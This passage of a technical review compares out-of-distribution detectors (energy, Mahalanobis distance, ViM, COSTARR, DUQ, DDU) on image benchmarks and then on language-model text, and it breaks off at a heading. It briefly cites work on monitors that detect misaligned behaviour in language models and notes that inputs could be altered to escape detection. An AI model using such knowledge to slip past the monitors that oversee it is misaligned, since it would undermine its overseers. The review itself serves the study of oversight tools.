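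Those gains may not carry over to inputs unlike the outliers used in training. Zhang and colleagues found that training on outliers helps mainly when the unfamiliar test inputs resemble them. Training on outliers can also make a model worse at its main task. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, a related method that trains the network to assign equal probability to every class when it sees an outlier. The method lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of familiar classes. Neither group tested energy margins, but a developer who uses them should check for both problems.

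### Cropped and shrunken scenes

In the original tests, energy without fine-tuning beat softmax on both datasets, but it beat Mahalanobis distance only on CIFAR-10. The average miss rate on CIFAR-10 was 51.0% for softmax, 33.0% for energy and 37.1% for Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-100, it was 80.4% for softmax, 73.6% for energy and 54.0% for Mahalanobis.

Two test sets suggest why such averages are hard to trust. Both come from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, but one contains crops and the other contains shrunken pictures. With the CIFAR-100 network, Mahalanobis distance missed 91% of the crops and energy missed 35%. On the shrunken pictures, Mahalanobis distance missed 21% and energy missed 79%.

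Zhang and colleagues left the shrunken version out of their benchmark because its obvious artefacts make detection trivial. Mahalanobis distance may therefore have been responding to traces of the resizing. That would be useful for finding a faulty image pipeline, but it is little evidence of whether the detector can identify a new kind of scene.

### No consistent winner

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, with the same training procedure throughout and no unfamiliar examples for tuning. Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, measured by AUROC. With only a tenth of the training data, those numbers fell to 7 and 3, probably because the covariance matrix takes many examples to estimate.

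They didn't test energy, but they ran ODIN without its changes to the pixels and at a temperature of 1,000. In this setup, ODIN ranks inputs almost exactly by the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. That score is fairly similar to energy, so the result gives some reason to prefer energy when training data are scarce.

Tajwar and colleagues also built two toy datasets to show that the inconsistency doesn't come from poor implementation. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the familiar data and the boundary between the classes. Distance to the nearest training example gives an AUROC of 1, while softmax gives 0 because it is more confident about every unfamiliar point than about any familiar one. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray familiar points, and softmax scores 1 while distance scores 0.325.

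The *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark of Zhang and colleagues includes energy scores. The table shows the scores' AUROCs for ResNets on near and far unfamiliar inputs.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
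| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.750 / 0.817 | 0.721 / 0.927 |

Energy's advantage over softmax is almost entirely on far inputs. Energy clearly beats plain Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it loses to relative Mahalanobis distance in four of the six comparisons. The benchmark predates Müller and Hein's unit-length scaling, so it doesn't show how energy compares with a good current distance detector.

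On the same ImageNet ResNet, ASH, a detector that alters the representation and then computes an energy-style score, did better than any score in the table, with AUROCs of 0.782 and 0.957. On a network trained on more heavily distorted pictures, its AUROCs were 0.822 and 0.961. ReAct, which caps unusually large values in the representation before computing energy, also did well. But both did much worse on transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better on transformers than on ResNets. A developer therefore can't choose a detector based on results from a different type of network.

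Results can also change from one field to another. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that many detectors' performance varied substantially on medical and industrial benchmarks, which are outside the settings researchers developed them for.

### ViM: energy plus a residual

Linear logits respond only to some directions in representation space. With prototypes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), moving an input from (0.8, 0) to (0.8, 100) leaves both linear logits unchanged, so its energy stays at −0.64. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine energy with a measure of what the logits miss:

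1. Find the directions in which the training representations are largest overall, after shifting the origin to remove the output layer's biases. The method keeps 512 of the 768 directions for a vision transformer.
2. For a new input, measure the length of the part of its representation that lies outside those directions. This is the residual.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that its average on training examples equals the average largest logit.
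4. Add the result to the ordinary logits as an extra "virtual" class, and use that class's softmax probability as the score.

Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by

$$\alpha\times\text{residual}+E$$

where $E$ is the ordinary energy at $T=1$. If familiar inputs vary mostly along the line through the two prototypes, the input at (0.8, 100) has a large residual and ViM flags it. An input at (10, 0) has almost no residual, though, so ViM accepts it for the same reason that linear energy does.

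With a ResNet-style network called BiT, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 across four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.866 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.841 for the residual alone and 0.785 for energy. With a vision transformer, it barely beat Mahalanobis distance, by 0.962 to 0.960. ViM did best on textures, which had the largest residuals. On iNaturalist's plant photographs, which had the smallest residuals, it came third with BiT, and Wang and colleagues give this as a limitation.

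Later tests were less favourable to ViM. It did worse than softmax on the near ImageNet inputs in the table above. Li and colleagues found that neither ViM nor a simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores consistently beat either score alone. The sum helped some models on textures but had no clear advantage on two other datasets. A hybrid can help when one score detects an unfamiliar input that the other misses, but not when both miss it.

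Researchers are still developing hybrids, such as *CORE* (2026), which scores confidence separately from the part of the representation at right angles to it. In CORE's benchmarks, logit-based scores such as softmax and energy were the most consistent group across network types. That consistency is a practical reason to use energy when a developer can't test several detectors.

### Mislabelled ImageNet pictures

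*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) compares energy directly with the scaled Mahalanobis detectors. Its benchmark contains 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that have an ImageNet label but show something outside its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. Annotators checked each picture against similar ImageNet classes and kept it only if they could agree on a specific label outside the thousand.

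They tested 21 detectors on eight networks. The table averages their published figures over the networks.

| Score | Miss rate at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 78.4% | 0.74 |
| Energy | 73.3% | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.7% | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 72.1% | 0.78 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 70.3% | 0.80 |
| ViM | 77.0% | 0.78 |

Scaled Mahalanobis distance has a clear lead in AUROC but almost none in the miss rate, which matters more to an overseer with a fixed threshold. The order also changes between networks. Energy missed fewer pictures than scaled Mahalanobis distance on SwinV2-B (73.4% compared with 76.5%) but more on a vision transformer (74.5% compared with 69.0%). With 655 pictures, each miss rate is uncertain by up to about four percentage points either way, so many of these differences could be due to chance. ASH, which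 had done very well on a ResNet, missed 95% on SwinV2-B.

The lowest miss rate for any of these combinations was 64.4%, from relative Mahalanobis distance with unit-length representations. This is far worse than the results on older test sets. For the network with the highest classification accuracy, the best detector missed 16.9% of the NINCO pictures but 65.0% of the mislabelled pictures.

These pictures are unusually hard, but mislabelled training pictures may also contribute to the high miss rates. ImageNet's training pictures went through a similar labelling process, so they probably include similar mistakes. If some barbs in the training set are also labelled "electric ray", the network has already been trained on barbs, even though the benchmark counts them as a new class.

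Rozumnyi and colleagues got lower miss rates by giving models names for things outside the known classes. They used models that represent pictures and text in the same space, where the representation of a class's name can serve as the prototype for that class. The NegLabel score is the share of a picture's total similarity that goes to the known names rather than to a list of outside names. This is equivalent to comparing two energies, one computed from the known names and the other from the outside names.

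Without names from outside the known classes, the best logit-based scores missed an average of 77.8% of new objects across eight such models. Adding about 19,600 names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of the known classes reduced this to 58.6%. Using the correct names of the new objects reduced it to 13.8%, so these models' representations mostly distinguish the new objects from the known classes.

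An overseer won't have the correct names in advance, and a poorly matched list can do much worse. On iNaturalist's plant photographs, the list of close relatives gave a miss rate of 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for a list of dictionary words chosen to be far from every ImageNet class.

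## Why can an unfamiliar input land close to a familiar prototype?

The correct names helped the image-and-text models because their representations already kept most new objects apart from the known classes. Other networks give an unfamiliar input nearly the same representation as a familiar one. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) called this *feature collapse*. Distances and logits depend only on the representation, so they can't separate the two inputs.

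### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a small example of how a good classifier can ignore an anomaly. Each input has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from a little noise. The best possible classifier uses only $x_1$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0). This is right if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a medical measurement, someone should look at that patient. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from them which case applies.

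Li and colleagues produced the same failure with photographs. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it labelled about 95% of new pictures from those classes correctly. But a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 at telling dogs from those classes, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the representations, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Fur or legs, which dogs also have, may be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck.

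An unfamiliar class doesn't have to look like a known one to be mistaken for it. Li and colleagues also trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it was about as confident on dogs as on real trucks. But close relatives of known classes are the more common problem. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for networks' tendency to confidently mistake these relatives for known classes.

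Training can encourage collapse. A distance-based layer gets a low loss when very different pictures of cats all land near one prototype, and the same mapping can also place pictures of other things there. van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that collapse happens more when the pictures within a class vary a lot. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how the usual training objective also directly encourages collapse in networks that end in a Gaussian process, a model whose confidence depends on how similar an input is to the training data.

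### How much information is left?

A detector can fail because the representation lacks the necessary information, or because the detector uses the available information badly. Li and colleagues tried to measure these two causes separately on four ImageNet networks (two ResNets and two vision transformers).

Researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the representations of ImageNet pictures from those of unfamiliar pictures, then tested it on held-out pictures. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector can't train on the unfamiliar inputs it will meet. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.9, they count the remaining 0.1 as error from indistinguishable features, which no detector using those features could remove. The oracle could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from ImageNet. The hardest was ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes from the larger ImageNet database that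 don't overlap in meaning with the usual thousand.

The oracle is linear, so it gives an estimate of the limit, not a strict bound. If unfamiliar inputs surrounded the familiar ones, a simple distance could separate them but no linear classifier could.

Next, Li and colleagues looked for the directions in representation space that matter for detection by applying principal component analysis to the familiar and unfamiliar representations together. This method finds the directions in which data vary most. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap between the detector and the oracle.

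Removing directions can help a lot. In the earlier example with 2,000 dimensions, a large shift in one direction gave an AUROC of only about 0.76. If 32 directions were kept, including the shifted one, the AUROC would be above 0.99.

But a developer would need to know which directions to keep. On one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it much worse on textures and on iNaturalist's plants. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions using familiar data alone. They did little better than the plain distance, and sometimes did worse, when tested with the vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

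Some of this error may have a simpler cause, which is that the detector Li and colleagues analysed does not scale representations to unit length. Müller and Hein found that this scaling helped most networks, so it is unclear how much of the 10-point gain a developer could get by scaling, without knowing anything about the unfamiliar inputs.

Detection also has a limit that no improvement to the network can remove. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter, no method can guarantee better results than guessing. Roughly, every useful detector accepts some kinds of input, and some source of unfamiliar inputs could always produce mostly those kinds. Good results on five test sets are therefore evidence about inputs that resemble those sets.

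Switching to logits doesn't avoid collapse. The logit-based scores that Li and colleagues tested missed over 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average, and did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures.

### Missing features and new features

Most unfamiliar inputs change a network's response somewhat. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that the change is mainly the absence of familiar features. A network trained on animals may have features for fur, beaks and paws. A teapot activates few of them, so all the logits are low and the detector flags it. The network probably has no feature for spouts, because nothing in its training required one.

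In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, pictures from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and pictures from the other four classes activated about six. Dietterich and Guyer checked whether the missing features described the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, blurred the object in each picture, and recorded which features became weaker. On 857 pictures of new kinds of object, those features accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit. In the picture least familiar to the network, the absence of those features lowered the largest logit by 6.2, while the absence of all the other features that responded to objects lowered it by 1.3.

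If the hypothesis is right, a partly hidden familiar object should cause a false alarm, like the dog behind the sofa in the first section's table. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by blurring the familiar objects and leaving the new ones sharp. The AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540.

They also expect a detector to miss a new object that appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the usual features. For example, a street scene with an ordinary car and a strange vehicle could pass as familiar. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. Someone could also deliberately alter an unfamiliar input so that it activates familiar features and escapes detection.

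They also predicted that the largest logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses only the features relevant to its own class. It did, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10, and 0.732 against 0.515 on the hard ImageNet split. This seems to be weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the blurring experiments, since the length of the representations can also make plain Mahalanobis distance fail.

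The hypothesis also explains the dogs that passed as cats. A dog activates most of the features that the network uses to recognise cats, so few of them are missing.

### Recovering what the output layer discards

Some information about new objects may reach the representation and then get lost in the output layer. To compute the logit for "cat", the layer multiplies each feature by a weight, and many of those weights are close to zero. The small weights keep features that matter for other classes from interfering with the "cat" logit, but they also hide unusual activity in those features. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this the attenuation hypothesis and proposes a score that uses the features both before and after the weighting.

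Suppose there are two features, the weights for "cat" are 1 and 0.01, and a typical cat has features (5, 0). An unfamiliar input with features (5, 20) gets a logit of 5.2, slightly higher than the cat's 5. Its features are very different from the cat's before weighting, but after weighting they are (5, 0.2), almost identical to the cat's.

COSTARR computes its score in three steps:

1. Join the features $h$ and the weighted features $h\odot w$ into one long vector, where $w$ contains the weights of the predicted class and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.
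2. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and its average over training examples that the network correctly assigned to that class, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the result by the largest logit, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

In the example, the cosine similarity is 1 for the typical cat and 0.33 for the unfamiliar input. The class average works as a prototype, and the method needs no retraining.

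Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five ImageNet networks. Their main measure counts both correct labels on known pictures and correct rejections of unknown ones, using a threshold fixed in advance on other data. COSTARR scored highest for every network on all four main unfamiliar datasets. But its lead over PostMax, which divides the largest logit by the length of the representation, varied a lot. On NINCO, COSTARR scored 0.788 and PostMax 0.758 with the Hiera-H network, compared with 0.756 and 0.755 with a large ConvNeXtV2.

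The paper's own tests of simpler versions only modestly support the claim that a detector needs both kinds of feature. With Hiera-H on NINCO, the full method scored 0.812 on a related measure, compared with 0.809 using only the unweighted features and 0.807 using only the weighted ones. On a ResNet-50, the full method scored 0.699, the unweighted features alone scored 0.681, and the weighted features alone scored 0.365, so an ordinary comparison with a class average provided most of the useful information there.

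COSTARR also can't recover anything the earlier layers discarded. If a dog and a cat have the same representation, multiplying it by weights gives the same result for both.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, go back to the input, which hasn't lost anything yet. Their detector uses a B-cos network, a design whose whole computation for a given picture reduces to one linear map. That map serves as an explanation of which parts of the picture the network used. The novelty score is

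$$1-\cos(\text{picture},\ \text{explanation})$$

so it is high when much of the picture played no part in the network's output. The detector adds this to the distance from the two nearest training examples. For semantic anomalies, such as an airplane among rockets, it applies the same idea to the output of an intermediate layer instead of to the pixels.

The combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.953 on eight benchmarks, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method, and it reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult ones. It did much worse than a specialised method at finding industrial defects, with an AUROC of 0.893 compared with 0.991. It also requires a B-cos network, so developers can't simply add it to a classifier they already use.

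### DUQ's gradient penalty

Other researchers try to prevent collapse during training. DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, combines a distance-based output layer with a penalty for ignoring changes in the input. It gives each class the score

$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $h$ is the representation, $e_c$ is the prototype, $W_c$ is a learned matrix for the class, $n$ is the number of dimensions of the prototype, and $\sigma$ controls how fast the score falls with distance. The prototype is a running average of its class's examples, after multiplication by $W_c$.

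Training treats each score as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. In the earlier example, the photograph of a cat was at distances 1 and 9 from the cat and dog prototypes, and the airplane was at 11 and 12. With $W_c$ and $n$ left out and $\sigma=3$, the cat scores 0.95 and 0.01, and the airplane scores about 0.001 and 0.0003. The airplane can therefore count as neither cat nor dog, but only if the network places it far from both prototypes.

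To encourage this, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\Big\rVert^2-1\right)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how much the total score changes when the pixels change slightly. The penalty is lowest when the length of the gradient is 1, so it discourages the score from changing too much or too little. A penalty that only limited large gradients would not prevent collapse, because a network that gave every picture the same representation would have zero gradient and incur no penalty.

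With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 0.906, so without the penalty the distance-based layer was worse than softmax at telling the two datasets apart. On a second pair of datasets, clothing and handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty, 0.955 with a weak penalty and 0.934 with a strong one.

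Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that their explanation of why the penalty works is speculative. The penalty measures only the overall length of the gradient, so a network can meet the target while ignoring most of the input. For instance, the function $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1, so a penalty of this form on $g$ would be zero. But $g$ ignores $x_2$, which is the failure in the example with two measurements.

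The gradient penalty also slows training. Each pass through the data took 103 seconds with it and 27 seconds without it. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the penalty. DUQ worked with spectral normalisation in place of the penalty and other settings carefully chosen, but DDU was more stable to train and gave better final results.

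### Spectral normalisation in SNGP and DDU

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances, by dividing the layer's weights by the largest factor by which they stretch any vector. The aim is for the network $f$ to satisfy

$$L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \le\ \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\ \le\ U\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and some positive constants $L$ and $U$. The left side rules out collapse, because different inputs must keep some distance between their representations.

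It may seem odd that limiting how much a layer stretches distances could stop it from shrinking them. This works because of the residual connections in networks such as ResNets, where a layer adds a change $g(x)$ to its input instead of replacing it. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\rVert\ \ge\ (1-c)\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

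so the layer can't bring two different inputs together.

A whole image classifier can't meet this condition for every pair of inputs, though. A CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and its representation usually has only a few hundred. Any continuous function from the larger space to the smaller one gives some different inputs the same representation. Spectral normalisation can therefore make collapse less likely but can't rule it out.

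SNGP, short for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, combines this technique with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether that output layer is necessary. Their method, DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), keeps the ordinary softmax layer and fits one Gaussian to each class's representations after training. A low density under these Gaussians means the input is unfamiliar, and a high softmax entropy means a familiar input is ambiguous. The density measure is close to a Mahalanobis detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

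The table shows their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, averaged over 25 runs. Each of the last three columns gives AUROCs for a different set of unfamiliar pictures.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
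| Five networks together, entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did about as well as an ensemble of five networks, with a fraction of the computation and no loss of accuracy. Its advantage over softmax was only about 0.02 to 0.03 on each dataset, including the two that contain photographs of other objects. DUQ did worse than softmax on all three, so a distance-based output layer doesn't guarantee better detection, even with the gradient penalty.

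These figures don't show how much of DDU's advantage comes from spectral normalisation, because DDU also uses a different score from the softmax baseline. Mukhoti and colleagues compared representations directly in an experiment with digits and clothing, and found that the densities overlapped in two older types of network but not in a ResNet with spectral normalisation. Because the networks also differed in architecture, this result supports the whole method more than any one part of it.

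### What the critics of these methods found

The best-known criticism comes from Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), who tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They agree that the methods detect unfamiliar inputs well, but when they distorted familiar pictures by increasing amounts, the uncertainty scores were a poor guide to how often the network was wrong. Applying some of the techniques for preventing collapse more strongly also did not reliably improve detection.

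DDU partly addresses the first objection because it uses density only to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and softmax to measure uncertainty about the label. A reviewer who took low density to mean "probably wrong" would be misreading the score.

Postels and colleagues raise a further objection that is harder to answer. Preserving distances between inputs requires a measure of distance, and spectral normalisation uses Euclidean distance, which for photographs means comparing pixels. Shifting a picture of a cat slightly can change many pixels, while a small marking that identifies a new species may change very few. A network could therefore preserve pixel distances well and still put the new species close to a familiar one.

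Stricter control over the network doesn't remove this problem. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's gradient penalty with a network whose structure limits how much distances can shrink or stretch. The limits then no longer depend on training, but they help only if the distances between inputs reflect the differences that matter for the task.

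Researchers still disagree about how much to trust these methods. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, presents uncertainty from representations as directly following the distribution of the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, recommends the methods when speed is critical but repeats the warning that their reliability depends on the network and its training. The survey's position fits the evidence better, because scores from representations can follow the training data only as well as the representations do.

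### Training on more classes

A network that has to distinguish more things has to keep more information. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 CIFAR-100 classes and another on those 10 plus 80 others. They tested both on 10 new classes, ignoring the 80 extra classes when computing the score. The extra training raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 0.757 to 0.886. Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.588 with the 90-class network, so better features alone did not make distances useful.

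Large-scale pretraining extends this idea, and Li and colleagues agree that it generally helps. On ImageNet-OOD, a detector using the largest logit missed 84.6% of unfamiliar pictures with a ResNet-18 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer pretrained on a huge set of web images. But even with that DINOv2 model, indistinguishable features left the oracle with more than 5% error, and the best real detector did worse.

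Li and colleagues take this as evidence that scale doesn't solve the underlying problem. A more optimistic reader could point out that the miss rate nearly halved, and that an oracle AUROC just under 0.95 means most of the necessary information is present. The disagreement is largely about whether a detector can find that information without examples of the unfamiliar inputs it should detect. Li and colleagues have the stronger case for now, because the helpful directions changed from one unfamiliar dataset to the next.

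Pretraining can also make a benchmark look easier than it is. Li and colleagues tested 54 networks and found a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD for some that were pretrained on the larger ImageNet database, which includes the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

More data from the same known classes does not have this benefit, because it does not make a new class any less unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian output layer, which represents uncertainty about its own weights, to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, this uncertainty shrank and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

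### Training on outliers

Developers can also train a network on examples of what it should reject, for instance by adding an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

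Outlier exposure adds no class. For $K$ classes, its loss is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p_y\right]+\alpha\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right]$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the right class and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when an outlier gets a probability of $1/K$ for every class.

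Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure, using varied photographs as the outliers and $\alpha=0.5$. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets but not on handwritten digits, perhaps because digits look so different from the photographs.

Training the network to have low confidence on a wide range of pictures also lowered its accuracy, apparently because its confidence fell on some pictures it could otherwise have labelled correctly. Accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and it fell by over 10% on pictures of the same classes from other collections and on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur, snow and similar distortions.

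Van Amersfoort and colleagues expected some conflict of this kind, because a network that responds to more kinds of change also responds to changes that don't affect the label. DUQ lost one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The larger loss from outlier exposure is harder to justify for a system that will regularly receive blurred or snowy pictures, since flagging them gives reviewers more work and labeling them anyway produces more wrong labels.

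## Do distances rank unfamiliar text correctly inside a language model?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose developers know which pictures they trained on. A language model is trained on much of the internet, so very little of what a user types is unlike anything in its training data. Distances may still be useful, but someone first has to decide what to measure them from.

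### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that developers often keep their training data secret, and that the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them. Models also go through several phases of training, and it is unclear which one should define what counts as familiar. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem with a toy model trained from scratch on simple computer-generated stories. Those stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo is new to the model.

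Researchers who study ordinary language models usually choose a reference set and measure distance from it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses the requests a specialised assistant is supposed to handle. Anything else counts as unfamiliar, and the system should reject it or send it elsewhere.

A large distance from a reference set means only that a text is unlike that set. A request for a poem may be very far from a collection of banking questions, yet the model could probably write the poem well. If the reference set contains only polite conversations, an insult counts as unfamiliar even though the model was trained on millions of insults. The choice of reference set therefore depends on which texts the overseer wants flagged, and a large distance alone can't show that the model is out of its depth.

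### Turning a text into one point

An image classifier usually gives each picture one representation, but a language model computes a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. A detector has to reduce these vectors to a single point. Many detectors use the last token's vector, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that vector can depend on the whole text. Others average the vectors of all the tokens.

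Averaging a text's token vectors can remove the difference a detector uses to recognize unfamiliar text. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The four positions are easy to tell apart, but every text has an average near (0, 0).

One detector learns how much weight to give each token. It was tested on a model trained to summarise BBC news, with CNN and Daily Mail articles as the unfamiliar inputs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar articles, Mahalanobis distance between averaged tokens missed 92.2% of the unfamiliar ones, and the learned weighting missed 12.9%. The gain was much smaller for a translation model, where the average miss rate fell from 80.5% to 75.3%.

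It isn't clear in advance whether the last token or the average of all tokens will work better. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) treated abstracts of psychology papers as familiar and those from other fields as unfamiliar. With one version of Mistral, the mean AUROC across ten detection methods was 0.638 for the last token and 0.397 for the average. With a version of Llama 3, it was 0.562 for the last token and 0.636 for the average. The last token did better in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), which tests detectors on misaligned behaviour.

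The choice of layer also matters. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reports that the last layer, which most earlier detectors used, was rarely the best for text, and that the best layer changed with the type of unfamiliar text. The paper proposes computing a score at every layer and combining the scores, which did about as well as picking the best layer with hindsight.

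Shaheen and Mendelson used sparse autoencoders, which re-express each vector as a small number of active features, to study Google's language model Gemma 2. Texts from the same domain shared the most features in the middle layers. Checking which features followed one another from layer to layer gave an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for checking each layer separately. But the method did badly with the smaller Gemma model on 150 narrowly defined types of request, many of which activated overlapping features.

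### Early success with chatbot requests

Distances also had an early success on the same set of requests, CLINC150. A chatbot has to work out what a user wants, such as a weather forecast or a bank transfer, and should notice when it doesn't support the request. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to sort requests into the 150 types, then measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest type. This distance had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the largest softmax probability, and a miss rate of 7.3% at 95% acceptance, compared with 12.5%.

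Fine-tuning made this possible by gathering requests of each type into a tight cluster, with the centres of different clusters at nearly right angles. Familiar requests then varied mainly in about 150 directions, one for each type. Unsupported requests varied more in the remaining directions, where the Mahalanobis distance magnifies small departures. Podolskiy and colleagues did not find this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

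The detector still wrongly accepted unsupported requests that closely resembled supported ones. For example, CLINC150 includes requests to send a text message, and the detector accepted a request to read one. The detector also needs enough examples of each request type. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2026) studied chatbots with as few as five examples per type. They found that the usual estimate of the covariance matrix worked poorly with so few examples, and proposed a corrected one.

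Larger models seemed to need less fine-tuning. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, measured distances between last-token vectors in LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. When the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from different datasets, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was at least 0.99. When both were banking requests of different types, the AUROC was 0.896 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which missed 56.8% of the unfamiliar requests, and 0.951 for the 65-billion-parameter model, which missed 25.5%.

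The near-perfect scores may overstate how much the distances reflect the texts' subject. One reference set was newsgroup posts, and the unfamiliar texts included single sentences from film reviews. The two also differ in format and length, and any of these differences could help a detector.

### AdaptiveGuard

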